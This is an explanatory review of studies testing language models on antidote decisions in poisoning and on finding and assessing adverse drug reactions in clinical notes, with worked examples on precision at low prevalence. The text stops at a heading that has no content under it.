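Once doctors suspect a poison, they have to decide whether it has an antidote, whether this patient needs it and how much to give. Developers hope language models will speed up these decisions, but how much that would help depends on the poison.

Cyanide, which people can breathe in during house fires, stops cells from using oxygen and can kill within minutes. AMBOSS, an online medical reference, describes cyanide poisoning as mainly a clinical diagnosis. Doctors rely on the circumstances, the patient's signs and quick blood tests such as lactate. They give the antidote early because a laboratory cyanide measurement would come too late.

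Methanol and ethylene glycol (antifreeze) do most of their damage after the body turns them into acids. The antidote fomepizole blocks the enzyme that starts this conversion, so it prevents new acid from forming but does not remove existing acid. Doctors have longer to act than with cyanide, but many hospitals can't measure methanol or ethylene glycol on site, so doctors there have to decide on treatment without a result.

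Acetylcysteine gives almost complete protection if treatment starts within about eight hours of a single paracetamol overdose, and less after that. If the three-year-old drank her syrup at 9 p.m., the hospital would take blood at 1 a.m., because the Rumack–Matthew chart starts at four hours, and would have the result by 3 a.m., two hours before the eight-hour mark. A model that found the guideline ten minutes faster would not help her. A model could make a large difference for a teenager who comes in vomiting nine hours after an overdose if it prompted staff to ask about tablets, because doctors could then start acetylcysteine without waiting for the blood test.

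Antidotes can also do harm. Flumazenil reverses benzodiazepines, but it can cause seizures in someone who takes benzodiazepines every day or who has also swallowed certain antidepressants. A model could therefore identify the benzodiazepine correctly and still suggest a dangerous treatment. Nitrites, the older cyanide antidotes, convert some of the blood's haemoglobin into a form that binds cyanide but cannot carry oxygen. This can worsen the lack of oxygen in a fire victim who has also breathed in carbon monoxide, which already blocks haemoglobin. Hydroxocobalamin avoids this problem because it binds cyanide directly.

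Poisoned patients often need no antidote. *Epidemiological analysis of acute poisoning cases based on Poison control center data* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,402 patients at 29 Chinese hospitals, each poisoned by a single type of substance. Doctors gave an antidote to 40% of all patients but to only 28% of those with drug poisoning. The highest rate, 71%, was for alcohol, which has no widely accepted antidote. A model fine-tuned on these records would probably learn to recommend an antidote for most patients with alcohol poisoning.

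### The steps between a suspicion and an antidote

According to AMBOSS, the risk from a poisoning depends on the substance, the route, the dose, the timing, and the patient's age and other illnesses. A doctor has to assess these before giving most antidotes, and each step can be delayed for a different reason.

| Step | Common cause of delay | What a language model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the poison | The patient's account is missing or wrong | Suggest poisons, and questions or tests that nobody has thought of |
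| Estimate the dose and time | Witnesses are unsure | Gather details from the ambulance, triage and poison-centre notes |
| Check the threshold for treatment | The blood sample has to wait, or the laboratory is slow | Find the right guideline |
| Check for reasons not to give the antidote | The medication list is long or in another record | Search the records for epilepsy, allergies and interacting drugs |
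| Calculate the dose | The doctor has never used the antidote | Find the dosing schedule |
| Obtain the drug | The hospital has none in stock | Prompt staff to order it sooner |

A language model could speed up the reading and searching involved in choosing a treatment, but not the blood tests or the delivery of an antidote from another hospital. It is also the wrong tool for calculating doses, because an ordinary calculator multiplies a dose by a weight without error if the weight entered is correct.

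Programs that aren't language models may do better at some of these steps. Yong and colleagues describe a system that detects poisoning by digoxin, a heart drug with its own antidote, from the heart tracing alone. It did about as well as experienced emergency and heart specialists. Yong and colleagues also describe a conventional machine-learning model that predicts how much naloxone a patient will need to keep breathing after the first dose, and for how long.

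Mistakes in the early steps carry over into the later ones. DeToxR, the Munich model, described a normal lactate as high. A doctor who accepted the same mistake about a fire victim might give a cyanide antidote the patient didn't need.

### Tests on written cases

The first tests were small. Abdel-Messih and Kamel Boulos (2023) gave an early version of ChatGPT one typical case of poisoning with an organophosphate pesticide and reported that it answered all their questions well.

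In *Assessing the Performance of ChatGPT in Medical Toxicology Through Simulated Case Scenarios*, Altundağ, Korkut and colleagues (2024) scored GPT-4o's advice on stabilising the patient, choosing tests, and treatment and follow-up in ten cases invented by one toxicologist. GPT-4o averaged 90.88%. It passed nine cases and was graded "improvable" on the tenth. Its average rose to 97.22% on a second test.

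Altundağ and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT could serve as a "next-generation poison information center", but ten cases are too few to support that. With nine passes out of ten, the true pass rate could be as low as about 56%. The higher score on a second attempt at the same cases also doesn't show that the model would do better on new ones, and a doctor treating a patient can't run a marked practice attempt first.

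Brown and colleagues tested seven chatbots on 25 difficult or rare cases. The best chatbot made only two more correct diagnoses than the worst. The initial treatment plans were good in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the chatbot. A chatbot with good plans in all 25 cases could still have a true failure rate of about 12%.

The mistakes in treatment advice are more worrying than the average scores. GPT-4.0 sometimes gave specific doses or antidote details that needed careful checking, and DeepSeek and Gemini were more prone to making recommendations without supporting evidence. Gemini had tied for the best diagnostic score, so a chatbot that is good at identifying the poison can still give unreliable advice about treating the poisoning.

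Özer, Bulbul and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of antidote choice, reported in *Performance of GPT-4o in the management of toxicological exposures*. They gave 30 scenarios based on real cases to GPT-4o and to 30 doctors training in emergency medicine, 16 junior and 14 senior. One medical toxicologist set the correct answers, and the researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with those answers.

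| Decision | GPT-4o | Senior trainees | Junior trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote | 0.710 | 0.704 | 0.451 |
| Treatment to remove the poison faster, such as dialysis | 0.632 | 0.551 | 0.293 |

If the toxicologist recommended an antidote in half of the scenarios, a kappa of 0.71 would mean about four disagreements in 30. Kappa also gives equal weight to an unnecessary antidote and a missing one. GPT-4o did as well as the senior trainees on antidotes and much better than the junior ones, which is a good reason to test it in hospitals where a junior doctor works alone at night. But Özer and colleagues compared separate sets of answers, so they didn't test whether junior doctors choose better after reading GPT-4o's advice. Those doctors might accept its mistakes too. Özer and colleagues recommend such systems only as a support, because of the risk of wrong recommendations.

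Wasp stings have no specific antidote, so a test on them covers treatment more broadly, including severe allergic reactions and organ damage. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Management of Wasp Stings Using Large Language Models*, put 50 questions to four chatbots. Eight experts rated every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness. The averages in the abstract don't match the scores that the paper reports for each topic:

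| Chatbot | Average in the abstract | Average of the topic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro (a subscription to Anthropic's chatbot) | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| ERNIE Bot 4.0 (from the Chinese company Baidu) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| ERNIE Bot 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The lower average for ChatGPT must be closer to the correct one, because ChatGPT received the top mark in only 111 of 800 ratings and so can't have averaged more than 4.14. Claude has a clear lead with either figure.

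Pan and colleagues then gave 20 complex clinical scenarios to the better chatbot of each pair. Claude averaged 4.8 for accuracy and ERNIE Bot 3.5 averaged 3.5. The paper also recommends ChatGPT for complex decisions, although ChatGPT was not tested on these scenarios. Another weakness is that the same eight experts wrote the questions and marked the answers, and four of them had helped write the Chinese consensus on treating wasp stings. A high score therefore means agreement with that consensus, which is useful in Hubei but perhaps less so in countries where bees cause most stings.

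Language models have their largest lead over humans on exam questions. Nogué-Xarau, Ríos-Guillermo and Amigó-Tadin (2026), in *Toxicology questions in Spanish medical licensing exams (MIR)*, gave 44 multiple-choice questions to seven free chatbots and to 30 clinicians from a toxicology working group. The chatbots got a median of 41 right and the clinicians 32. But the clinicians answered from memory, while the chatbots had internet access, and the Spanish health ministry publishes the questions with the correct answers. About half of the questions concerned drug reactions rather than poisonings. Nogué-Xarau and colleagues write that their study can't show that chatbots improve patient care.

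*The Potential and Pitfalls of ChatGPT in Toxicological Emergencies* reports a similar lead for ChatGPT, which answered 89% of questions from a toxicology study guide correctly, compared with 56% for medical trainees. ChatGPT did less well on questions about children and on complex cases, where doctors are most likely to want help.

### Real questions from doctors

Hannover Medical School in Germany runs a drug information centre, where physicians and pharmacists answer colleagues' questions about medicines. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, entered 70 consecutive questions from 2023 into ChatGPT exactly as the doctors had written them, in German and with unexplained abbreviations. Nearly all the questions were about individual patients. Three evaluators with different amounts of experience compared ChatGPT's answers with the centre's.

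All three evaluators preferred the centre's answers in 97% to 100% of cases. They found factual errors in 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's answers and in 6% to 17% of the centre's. The most experienced evaluator found the most errors in both sets of answers. ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, against 77 for the centre's.

The physicians and ChatGPT also made different kinds of mistakes. The physicians' worst errors were omissions, such as failing to mention that two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. ChatGPT described tazobactam, which is part of an antibiotic combination, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A doctor would probably spot the mistake about insulin, but a similar mistake about an antidote the doctor had never used would be much harder to spot.

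The study has serious limits. It used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the paper came out, and current models would almost certainly make fewer errors of this kind. The evaluators were also authors of the paper, and they could tell which answers came from ChatGPT in at least 69 of the 70 cases, so the blinding failed.

Krichevsky and colleagues report that other studies of real questions reached conflicting results. In a Danish study by Helgestad and colleagues, evaluators rated GPT-3.5's answers as equal to or better than the physicians' in 80% of 49 cases, and GPT-4's in 98%, but the evaluators knew the source of each answer. In a study by Morath and colleagues, 38% of ChatGPT's answers to 50 questions were false and 26% carried a high risk of severe harm. None of the services studied deals mainly with poisonings, so the results are only indirect evidence about antidotes.

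### Why written cases are easier

The person who writes a vignette knows the answer and includes the clues that lead to it. The patient usually remembers what he took and when. In a real emergency department, the substance may be unknown, the time may be a guess, and the important detail may be mixed in with 20 irrelevant ones. The Munich admission reports typically named one class of drug when the urine contained three, so a model working only from such a report could choose the right treatment for one class and miss the other two.

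Test results also depend on which cases are chosen. Toxicologists tend to write vignettes about poisonings with interesting treatments, so a model that always suggests an antidote will do well on them. The same model would have been wrong for most drug poisonings in the Chinese hospitals.

The form of the answer also matters, because choosing one of four options is easier than writing a full prescription, in which any line can be dangerous. For *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, clinicians wrote eight detailed cases of intensive-care patients and asked four models from 2023 to list all the medicines each patient should receive. A panel of seven clinicians found life-threatening recommendations in 16% to 57% of the lists, depending on the model, and would have continued only 55% to 67% of the recommended medicines. These cases were invented too, so models can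 score poorly on invented cases if the task is realistic enough.

It is hard to say how much each of these explains, because the studies of real questions mostly used older models than the vignette studies did. The best evidence that the cases themselves matter comes from triage, where GPT-4o, given the same prompt, did far better on handbook cases than on American hospital records. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for antidotes.

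### Searching a trusted database

Many of the errors in these studies are wrong facts about drugs, and retrieval-augmented generation from a curated toxicology database should reduce those. But finding the right passage is difficult because entries about different drugs use much the same words. Rao and colleagues designed the search in their LiverTox system to favour the entry for the right drug and to give more weight to the relevant sections. An antidote tool would need a similar design, because the schedules for different paracetamol products or age groups can look very alike. LiverTox itself covers liver injury caused by medicines and was not designed for choosing antidotes.

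Companies already sell such tools. Merative, which owns the drug and toxicology database Micromedex, describes a timed trial of its AI search in *The value of artificial intelligence in clinical toxicology*. Merative reports that the search found the correct dose of penicillin G for amanita mushroom poisoning faster than an experienced toxicology consultant searching the same database by hand. This is a vendor's claim about one question and one consultant, and it doesn't include the times.

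Merative also argues that general chatbots are unsafe. It cites a 2024 study in which, it writes, 15.8% of observers thought that the AI texts contained major errors or omissions. This seems to be *Comparing answers of artificial intelligence systems and clinical toxicologists*, by Nogué-Xarau, Ríos-Guillermo and Amigó-Tadín. But in its abstract, 15.8% is the share of chatbot answers that experts thought a toxicologist had probably written. The experts gave the chatbots' answers an average of 7.2 out of 10 for knowledge, so the abstract is fairly favourable to general chatbots.

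Retrieval does not correct a wrong diagnosis. If a doctor asks about the wrong poison, a good database will return the wrong antidote, even if the dose it lists is accurate.

### Time to antidote

No study appears to have measured whether a language model gets antidotes to patients sooner, or whether poisoned patients do better when their doctors use one. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because these tools are proposed mainly to speed up treatment. In 2025 Yong and colleagues were still calling for prospective trials and for research on how much time such tools save. The ACMT (2026) programme for its March meeting lists 15 oral research abstracts. Only one has a title that mentions AI, and it concerns AMIGO, a model that predicts which people who call a poison centre from home need hospital care.

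The response times that researchers have reported are a poor guide to emergencies. The Spanish chatbots finished their 44 multiple-choice questions in about a minute, while the clinicians took 42 minutes, but treating a patient is different from answering multiple-choice questions. Krichevsky and colleagues estimate that their centre's experts usually needed between 30 minutes and two hours per answer, against a few seconds for ChatGPT. They didn't measure this, and they point out that correcting a chatbot's draft might sometimes take longer than writing a new answer.

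If a model suggests a dose at the bedside in ten seconds and the doctor then spends five minutes checking it in a reference work, the doctor has saved no time compared with opening the reference work first. A model would save time mainly when it suggests something the doctor had not considered, such as cyanide poisoning in a patient pulled from a fire. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the time from arrival to antidote with and without the model. They already study hospital outcomes when the advice comes from people. *Association between bedside medical toxicology consultation and hospital triage and resource utilization*, for example, looks at length of stay and selected treatments in matched groups of patients.

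The nearest thing to evidence from real care is a 2024 case report from Turkey, which Yong and colleagues describe. A patient became restless and began to hallucinate two hours after drinking a herbal tea. No botanist was available, so the doctors asked Google's Gemini to identify a seed from the plant. Gemini named *Datura stramonium*, which is poisonous. The doctors treated the patient successfully on that basis, and a botanist later confirmed the identification. The case shows how a model could help when there is no expert to ask. But doctors are much less likely to write up a case in which a chatbot named the wrong plant, so one success doesn't show how often such identifications are right.

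## Can a language model find drug reactions in clinical notes?

Harm from treatment is often recorded only in the patient's notes. A doctor who sees a rash after an antibiotic will usually write it down and stop the drug, but the regulator learns of it only if someone also sends a spontaneous report. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (2026), a Canadian study, cites an estimate that up to 90% of adverse drug events never reach the structured, searchable part of a record.

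Hospitals also assign diagnosis codes, but these miss some reactions. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (2025), a review of 39 articles, describes a program that read cancer patients' notes and found 30% more cases of immune reactions than were recorded in the codes. People can read the notes instead, but this took about 15 minutes per case in another study in the review. Notes can also contain reactions that no one recognised, because the doctor wrote down the drug and the new symptom but attributed the symptom to something else.

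Most researchers say they are looking for "adverse drug events", but several of them leave out overdoses and dosing errors, so their target is closer to adverse drug reactions.

### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a triage nurse writes this note: "74-year-old woman, amlodipine for high blood pressure, started trimethoprim three days ago for urine infection, itchy rash since last night, no shortness of breath, rash with penicillin as a child."

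The program first has to find the drugs (amlodipine, trimethoprim and penicillin) and everything that could be an event (high blood pressure, the urine infection, last night's rash, shortness of breath and the childhood rash). Three drugs and five events make 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the program has to decide whether the note describes a reaction that the patient has now.

| Pair | Decision | Reason |
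|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim and last night's rash | Keep | The rash began soon after she started the drug |
| Trimethoprim and the urine infection | Drop | The infection is the reason for the prescription |
| Amlodipine and high blood pressure | Drop | Again the reason for the prescription |
| Penicillin and the childhood rash | Drop | An old allergy |
| Trimethoprim and shortness of breath | Drop | The patient denies the symptom |
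| Amlodipine and last night's rash | Probably drop | Possible, but nothing in the note points to it |

Only one pair is right. The last row comes close to a different task, judging whether a drug really was the cause.

Language models find drug names more easily than events. In one test described in the 2025 review, GPT-4 was given five examples and reached an F1 score of about 0.92 for drug names, but only 0.52 to 0.69 for events. Linking a drug to a symptom is harder still. The Canadian researchers examined the 187 pairs that their best system had missed, and in 180 of them it had found both the drug and the symptom but failed to connect them.

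Researchers can also give a model the simpler task of deciding whether a note contains a reaction at all. Schreier, Yazdani and colleagues describe this in *Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* as a way to sort large collections of notes before people or other programs look more closely.

### Vaccine reactions and overdoses in triage notes

The best evidence from emergency departments is about vaccine reactions. The Australian state of Victoria collects triage notes from most of its public hospitals, usually within 15 minutes of the nurse's assessment. *Actively evaluating and learning the distinctions that matter* (Khademi, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that now searches these notes every day for possible vaccine reactions.

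A note counts as positive if the patient or a health worker has connected the problem with a recent vaccine. For example, chest pain the day after a second Pfizer dose counts, but a monkey bite in somebody who has come back for a second rabies vaccine doesn't.

The researchers started with a model trained on biomedical text and fine-tuned it on 700 varied notes, which a clinician estimated would take about two hours to label. This first version found 94% of the reactions, but only 18% of its alerts were right. Over three more rounds, the researchers labelled notes that the model had misclassified or classified with low confidence, and added them to the training data. They also made artificial pairs of notes to train the model not to treat a symptom alone as a drug reaction. For example, they took a note about abdominal pain that began 30 minutes after a flu vaccine, deleted the vaccine, and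 labelled the shortened note as negative.

The final version reached 96% precision and 99% recall on 1,806 labelled notes, compared with 70% and 79% for a keyword search. The recall figure is probably too high, because it counts only the reactions that a model or a keyword search had already picked out, and because the researchers took some of their training notes from the same pool.

A test on a full month of notes is more convincing. From 145,852 notes, the model produced 286 alerts, about ten a day, and 266 were correct. The false alerts included a patient who had drunk a shot of tequila, one who felt unwell after injecting the diabetes drug Mounjaro, several whose backs hurt after vacuuming, and one who had accidentally injected an animal vaccine. A search of the remaining notes for vaccine words found no missed reactions, but it could not find reactions that nobody had connected with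 a vaccine.

To be useful for surveillance, an alert should also name the vaccine. Khademi, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, fine-tuned two small Llama models on 589 of these notes and tested them on 259 others. The larger model, with three billion parameters, was right on 86.5% of the notes. The smaller one was right on 81.5% after fine-tuning and 68.7% with instructions alone. On the simpler question of whether a note named a vaccine at all, hand-written rules did nearly as well as the fine-tuned models (F1 of 0.95 against 0.97), but the rules took much more work to write and maintain.

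In Australia in 2010, a flu vaccine led to a rise in fever-related seizures among young children, and reviews found that reports had come in late and incomplete. In *Near Real-Time Syndromic Surveillance of Emergency Department Triage Texts*, Khademi, Palmer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested programs that look for the seizures themselves in triage notes. Such a program could catch reactions that nobody had linked to a vaccine, but only if someone compares the number of seizures with the usual number.

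There is less evidence on overdoses. The Victorian team cites a 2022 project on detecting self-harm and suicidal thoughts in triage notes, for which researchers labelled thousands of records by hand. Self-harm includes deliberate overdoses, but it also includes other injuries and excludes accidental overdoses. A system for drug reactions would not fill the gap. The three-year-old's triage note, "possible paracetamol ingestion, alert, playing", records a drug but no harm, so a program that looks for drug–event pairs should correctly find nothing in it. An overdose count based on that program would miss the case, so the two uses need separate labels and tests.

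### Small models trained on labelled notes

Vaccine reactions are unusually easy to find because few notes mention a vaccine, and in those that do, the nurse has often already linked it to the symptoms. Reactions to other drugs can be harder to find in older patients, who may take several drugs a day and whose notes list many symptoms.

The Canadian study dealt with such patients. It used pharmacy records from Manitoba to find people aged 55 and over who had switched from one drug to another of the same type within 30 days, since a reaction is one reason to switch. It then took the family doctor's note from around the time of the switch. The first wave of 258 notes was limited to patients who had visited an emergency department in the week before, and the second wave of 827 notes had no such limit. Two pharmacy students labelled the notes together and marked a reaction even where the doctor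 had not suspected one.

The emergency visits were meant to raise the share of notes containing a reaction, but 26% of the first wave contained one, compared with 35% of the second. Part of the reason may be that the first wave included people who had switched antibiotics, and doctors often switch antibiotics because the first one isn't working. The notes in both waves came from family practices, so even the first wave gives only indirect evidence about notes written in emergency departments.

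The researchers trained several models on 868 notes and tested them on the other 217, of which 71 contained a reaction. The best system used a large language model to turn each note into a list of numbers and a small trained network to classify it. It had a precision of 72%, a recall of 74% and an F1 score of 0.73. Flagging every note would have given an F1 score of 0.49. Smaller models of the BERT family, trained on the original notes, scored 0.60 and 0.64.

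Nearly all the systems improved when another language model first rewrote the notes in a standard layout and spelled out the abbreviations. BioBERT's score rose from 0.60 to 0.70. But the test had only 71 positive notes, so each score is uncertain by about 0.10 either way, and the order of the systems could easily change. The researchers checked only 12 rewritten notes for invented content.

Models trained in one place may do worse in another. Few researchers test this directly, but Murphy, Mishra and colleagues (2025) did in *Detection of Adverse Drug Events in Dutch clinical free text documents*. They trained their models on 102 intensive-care notes from an Amsterdam hospital that each described a kidney injury caused by a drug, then tested them on 100 discharge letters from two other hospitals, where none of the reactions was a kidney injury. The best model still found between 67% and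 74% of the letters that contained a reaction, which is a good result for so little training data.

### Large models given only instructions

A large model that follows written instructions does not need labelled notes for training, but researchers still need some to test it. They also have to do some preparation. Ludwig, Wang and colleagues (2026) went through six versions of their method in *A Large Language Model for Extracting Post-marketing Adverse Drug Events*.

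The largest test of this approach looked for reactions to immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that release a brake on the immune system and may lead it to attack the patient's own lungs, bowel, skin or glands. In *irAE-GPT*, Bejan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models on the records of 442 patients: 100 from Vanderbilt, 70 from the University of California, San Francisco, and 272 from trials run by the drug company Roche. They gave the models a prompt that listed the drugs and the possible reactions, with synonyms for some of them, and had the models answer yes or no for each reaction in each note. Clinical experts had already reviewed the same patients.

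When reactions were grouped by organ, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.56 at Vanderbilt, 0.66 in San Francisco and 0.62 on the Roche reports. The models produced too many false positives. For specific reactions, only about four in ten of their positive results were correct at each site.

The Vanderbilt patients had 264 notes each on average, which makes false alarms almost inevitable. If a model wrongly reports a particular reaction in 1% of notes, and its errors are independent, 93% of patients with 264 notes will have at least one false alarm for that reaction. The researchers therefore required a minimum number of positive notes before they counted a patient as having the reaction, and for GPT-4o the best minimum was 18. But this would miss a mild reaction that doctors mentioned in only five notes. The researchers also chose the minimum using the same patients they used to score the model, which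 probably inflates the Vanderbilt result slightly.

They also read 261 notes with false alarms. In 186 of them (71%), the patient had the problem but the note gave another cause or none. In 44, the note mentioned the reaction only as a possibility or a risk, or in connection with someone else. In 22 (8%), the model was right and the human reviewers had missed a real reaction. Correcting those labels would raise precision by only a few points. Vanderbilt Health quotes Bejan as saying that the performance "does not rise to the level required for clinical decision support". He thinks the method could still help researchers collect cases from many hospitals.

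Models trained for this task appear to do better. The 2025 review describes two fine-tuned versions of SciBERT, a small model, that scored about 0.84 and 0.85 on immune reactions. Their scores come from different patients and labels, so the gap is only suggestive.

*Relationship Extraction for Adverse Drug Events in Clinical Notes* compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and fine-tuned versions of them on the harder task of pairing each drug with its adverse event. The data were 505 hospital notes from a public collection and 2,555 outpatient notes from a medical centre in New England. GPT-4o did best with an F1 score of 0.524, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.381. Both models reported old allergies as new reactions and sometimes mistook the reason for a prescription for its side effect.

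### Adding rules and retrieved examples

Such mistakes follow a pattern, so a developer can describe them in the prompt or show the model similar cases with the right answers. *Intelligent Framework for Adverse Drug Event Identification Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested both on Chinese hospital notes. One prompt contained only basic instructions. A second added rules telling the model to ignore old reactions, drugs given as a precaution, and symptoms with other causes. A third added retrieval, in which a search program took each part of the note, found the five most similar passages in a store of 5,144 labelled notes, and put them into the prompt.

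Another language model drafted the labels, and clinical pharmacists checked and corrected them. On a test set of 2,510 notes, about half of which contained a reaction, retrieval raised GPT-4o's recall from 0.64 to 0.92. DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval did best (F1 score 0.96).

The researchers then tried DeepSeek on samples of 1,000 notes in which reactions were much rarer, at 4.6%. Their published rates translate into these counts:

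| Prompt | Reactions found, out of 46 | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 39 | 38 | 51% |
| With written rules | 42 | 15 | 74% |
| With rules and retrieved cases | 43 | 17 | 72% |

The written rules brought most of the benefit, removing more than half of the false alerts while adding a few paragraphs to the prompt. With retrieval added, the model found one or two more reactions and raised about two more false alerts.

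The paper's own counts don't fit the 4.6% it presents as the natural rate. The researchers split their usable notes at random into two parts, and in one part 2,789 of 5,535 notes contained a reaction. Those notes and the positive notes in the retrieval store make up at least a quarter of all the notes collected, so the researchers probably drew the test samples in a way that kept reactions rare. The paper also doesn't mention removing the stored notes from these samples, so the search may have returned the correct answers for some of the notes being tested. The version with written rules alone couldn't have benefited from this, and its specificity was about the same (0.9845, against 0.9821 with retrieval), so the specificity figure is probably sound for these hospitals.

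All three models in the study misclassified the same 15 notes in the balanced test set. In 12 of those, the models reported a reaction that the pharmacists had rejected. Three described reactions to blood transfusions, which the researchers did not count as drug reactions. In others, a doctor had stopped a drug to prevent harm, or had warned the family about side effects that had not happened.

### Why the scores differ so much

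| Records | What the program had to get right | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria, triage notes | Whether the note describes a suspected vaccine reaction | 0.97 |
| China, balanced test set | Whether the note contains a reaction, with at least one drug or symptom matching | 0.96 |
| China, samples with few reactions | The same | 0.82 |
| Manitoba, family doctors' notes | Whether the note contains a reaction | 0.73 |
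| Vanderbilt, San Francisco and Roche | Which organs reacted in each patient | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| New England and a public collection | Each drug paired with its event | 0.52 |
| Manitoba, the same notes as above | Each drug paired with its event | 0.34 |

Most of this spread comes from differences in the tasks. In Manitoba, the score on the same notes fell from 0.73 to 0.34 when a program had to name the drug and the symptom as well as flag the note. In the Chinese samples, the same DeepSeek answers scored 0.82 when one matching drug or symptom was enough, and 0.57 when the sentence, every drug and every reaction had to match.

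Models also score high when they do only one of the steps. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review, reports that GPT-4 scored 0.921 at finding the names of reactions when the prompt included an error-correction step. Murphy and colleagues cite small models that scored 0.97 at linking drugs to events in public notes from 2018, apparently with the drugs and events already marked. GPT-4o's final score of 0.524 came from a test that partly used notes from that year's public collections, but it had to find the drugs and events as well as link them.

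A model's score also depends on the share of notes that contain a drug reaction. DeepSeek's F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.82 when that share dropped from about half to one in 22. Its recall hardly changed, but there were many more notes without a reaction that it could wrongly flag.

The labels also followed different standards. In Victoria, the note had to link the reaction to a drug, so the model only had to recognise a link that somebody had written down. In Manitoba, the students marked reactions that the doctor had missed, so a program had to infer the link. One of the language models there tended to attribute swollen ankles to heart failure or kidney disease before amlodipine, a common cause. Many doctors would do the same, which is partly why such reactions go unreported.

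Most systems were tested on notes from the same hospitals that supplied their training notes or examples. Schreier and colleagues name the lack of outside testing as one of the main obstacles to wider use. Models newer than GPT-4o would probably raise the lower scores, but scores for flagging notes would still not be comparable with scores for pairing drugs and symptoms.

### One reaction in a hundred notes

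A hospital can't tell from these F1 scores how many alerts it would have to deal with, because that depends on how rare reactions are in its notes. Suppose it runs a program with a recall of 0.90 and the Chinese system's specificity of 0.9821 on 10,000 notes, 1% of which contain a reaction.

There are 100 notes with a reaction, and the program finds 90 of them. Of the other 9,900 notes it wrongly flags 1.79%, or 177. The hospital gets 267 alerts, and 90 / 267 is 34%, so about one alert in three is right. In general,

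precision = recall × share / (recall × share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share)),

where "share" is the proportion of notes that contain a reaction. With the same program and other shares, the results for 10,000 notes are:

| Notes with a reaction | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 161 | 85% |
| 1% | 90 | 177 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 179 | 5% |

The number of false alerts barely changes, because nearly all the notes are negative in every row. The true alerts shrink with the share.

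The Manitoba researchers made a similar calculation for their best system, which had a lower specificity of about 86%. If fewer than one note in 1,000 contained a reaction, they expected roughly 74 true alerts and 14,300 false ones per 100,000 notes, a precision of about 0.5%, compared with 72% in their test.

Vaccine reactions are also rare in Victoria, at about one note in 550, but 93% of the model's alerts were correct. It wrongly flagged only 20 of about 145,600 negative notes, a specificity of 99.99%. At the Chinese system's specificity, it would have raised about 2,600 false alerts that month. A general search for drug reactions is unlikely to come close to the Victorian results, because drug names are more common in triage notes than vaccine words.

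### What it costs to check the alerts

Checking all 267 alerts would take 67 hours at 15 minutes each, the time the manual reviews took, or about 45 minutes for each real reaction. Short triage notes might need only two minutes each, for a total of nine hours. Reading all 10,000 notes at a minute each would take 167 hours, so the program saves time even with two wrong alerts out of three, as long as somebody was going to read the notes anyway. Most hospitals don't read them, so for those hospitals the alerts are new work.

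Although all three models in the Chinese study got the same 15 notes wrong, each also made between 38 and 73 errors that the other two avoided. Requiring two models to agree before a person sees an alert would therefore remove many false alerts, but it would also miss some real reactions.

Low precision is acceptable when a trained person checks every alert and a missed reaction costs more than a wasted check. Murphy and colleagues have this use in mind, with the program passing letters to clinical pharmacists, who judge the cause and record the confirmed reactions. They therefore also set their models' alert thresholds by the F2 score, which counts recall more heavily than precision:

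F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The program in the example has an F1 score of only 0.49 but an F2 score of 0.67. It would also be useful for research on a known reaction, because the researchers would check each case before including it.

False findings do more harm if nobody checks them. If a program added every reaction it found to the patients' allergy lists, 177 patients in the example would get a false entry, and some of them might later go without the best antibiotic because of it. Alerts that interrupt a doctor during treatment also need high precision, because a doctor who finds that two out of three are wrong will soon stop reading them.

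## Can a language model judge whether a drug was the cause and reveal a new danger?

A program that links trimethoprim to an itchy rash in a triage note has found only a suspected drug reaction. The drug may not have caused the rash, and if it did, the case adds little, because doctors have long known that trimethoprim can cause rashes. Drug regulators therefore carry out causality assessment, a structured judgement of how likely it is that the drug caused the event in one patient. They also look across many patients for a safety signal, which is evidence that a drug may cause a previously unknown harm.

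### Judging one patient

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the WHO's international database of suspected drug reactions, publish a widely used six-category scale for judging whether a drug caused an event. An assessor chooses a category by asking whether the event followed the drug at a plausible interval, whether an illness or another drug could explain it, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug, and whether the event came back when the patient took the drug again.

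The 74-year-old woman with the rash could end up in any category, depending on what else her doctors learn:

| Category | What the assessor needs | What would put the rash there |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other good explanation, improvement after stopping and, where necessary, a return on restarting | The rash fades when she stops trimethoprim and returns when another doctor prescribes it again |
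| Probable | Plausible timing, other explanations unlikely, improvement after stopping | The rash fades within days of stopping |
| Possible | Plausible timing, but something else could also explain the event, or nobody knows what happened after stopping | The triage note as it stands |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and another explanation that fits | The rash began before the first tablet, after she changed washing powder |
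| Conditional | More data needed, and somebody is collecting them | The pharmacy is checking when she started the drug |
| Unassessable | Too little or contradictory information, and no way to get more | A report contains only "rash, antibiotic", and the sender cannot be reached |

Most reactions a program finds in triage notes will count as "possible" at first, because the nurse writes the note before anyone knows whether the problem goes away. A rating of "certain" is rare, since doctors seldom restart a drug they think harmed the patient.

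### Four models against three experts

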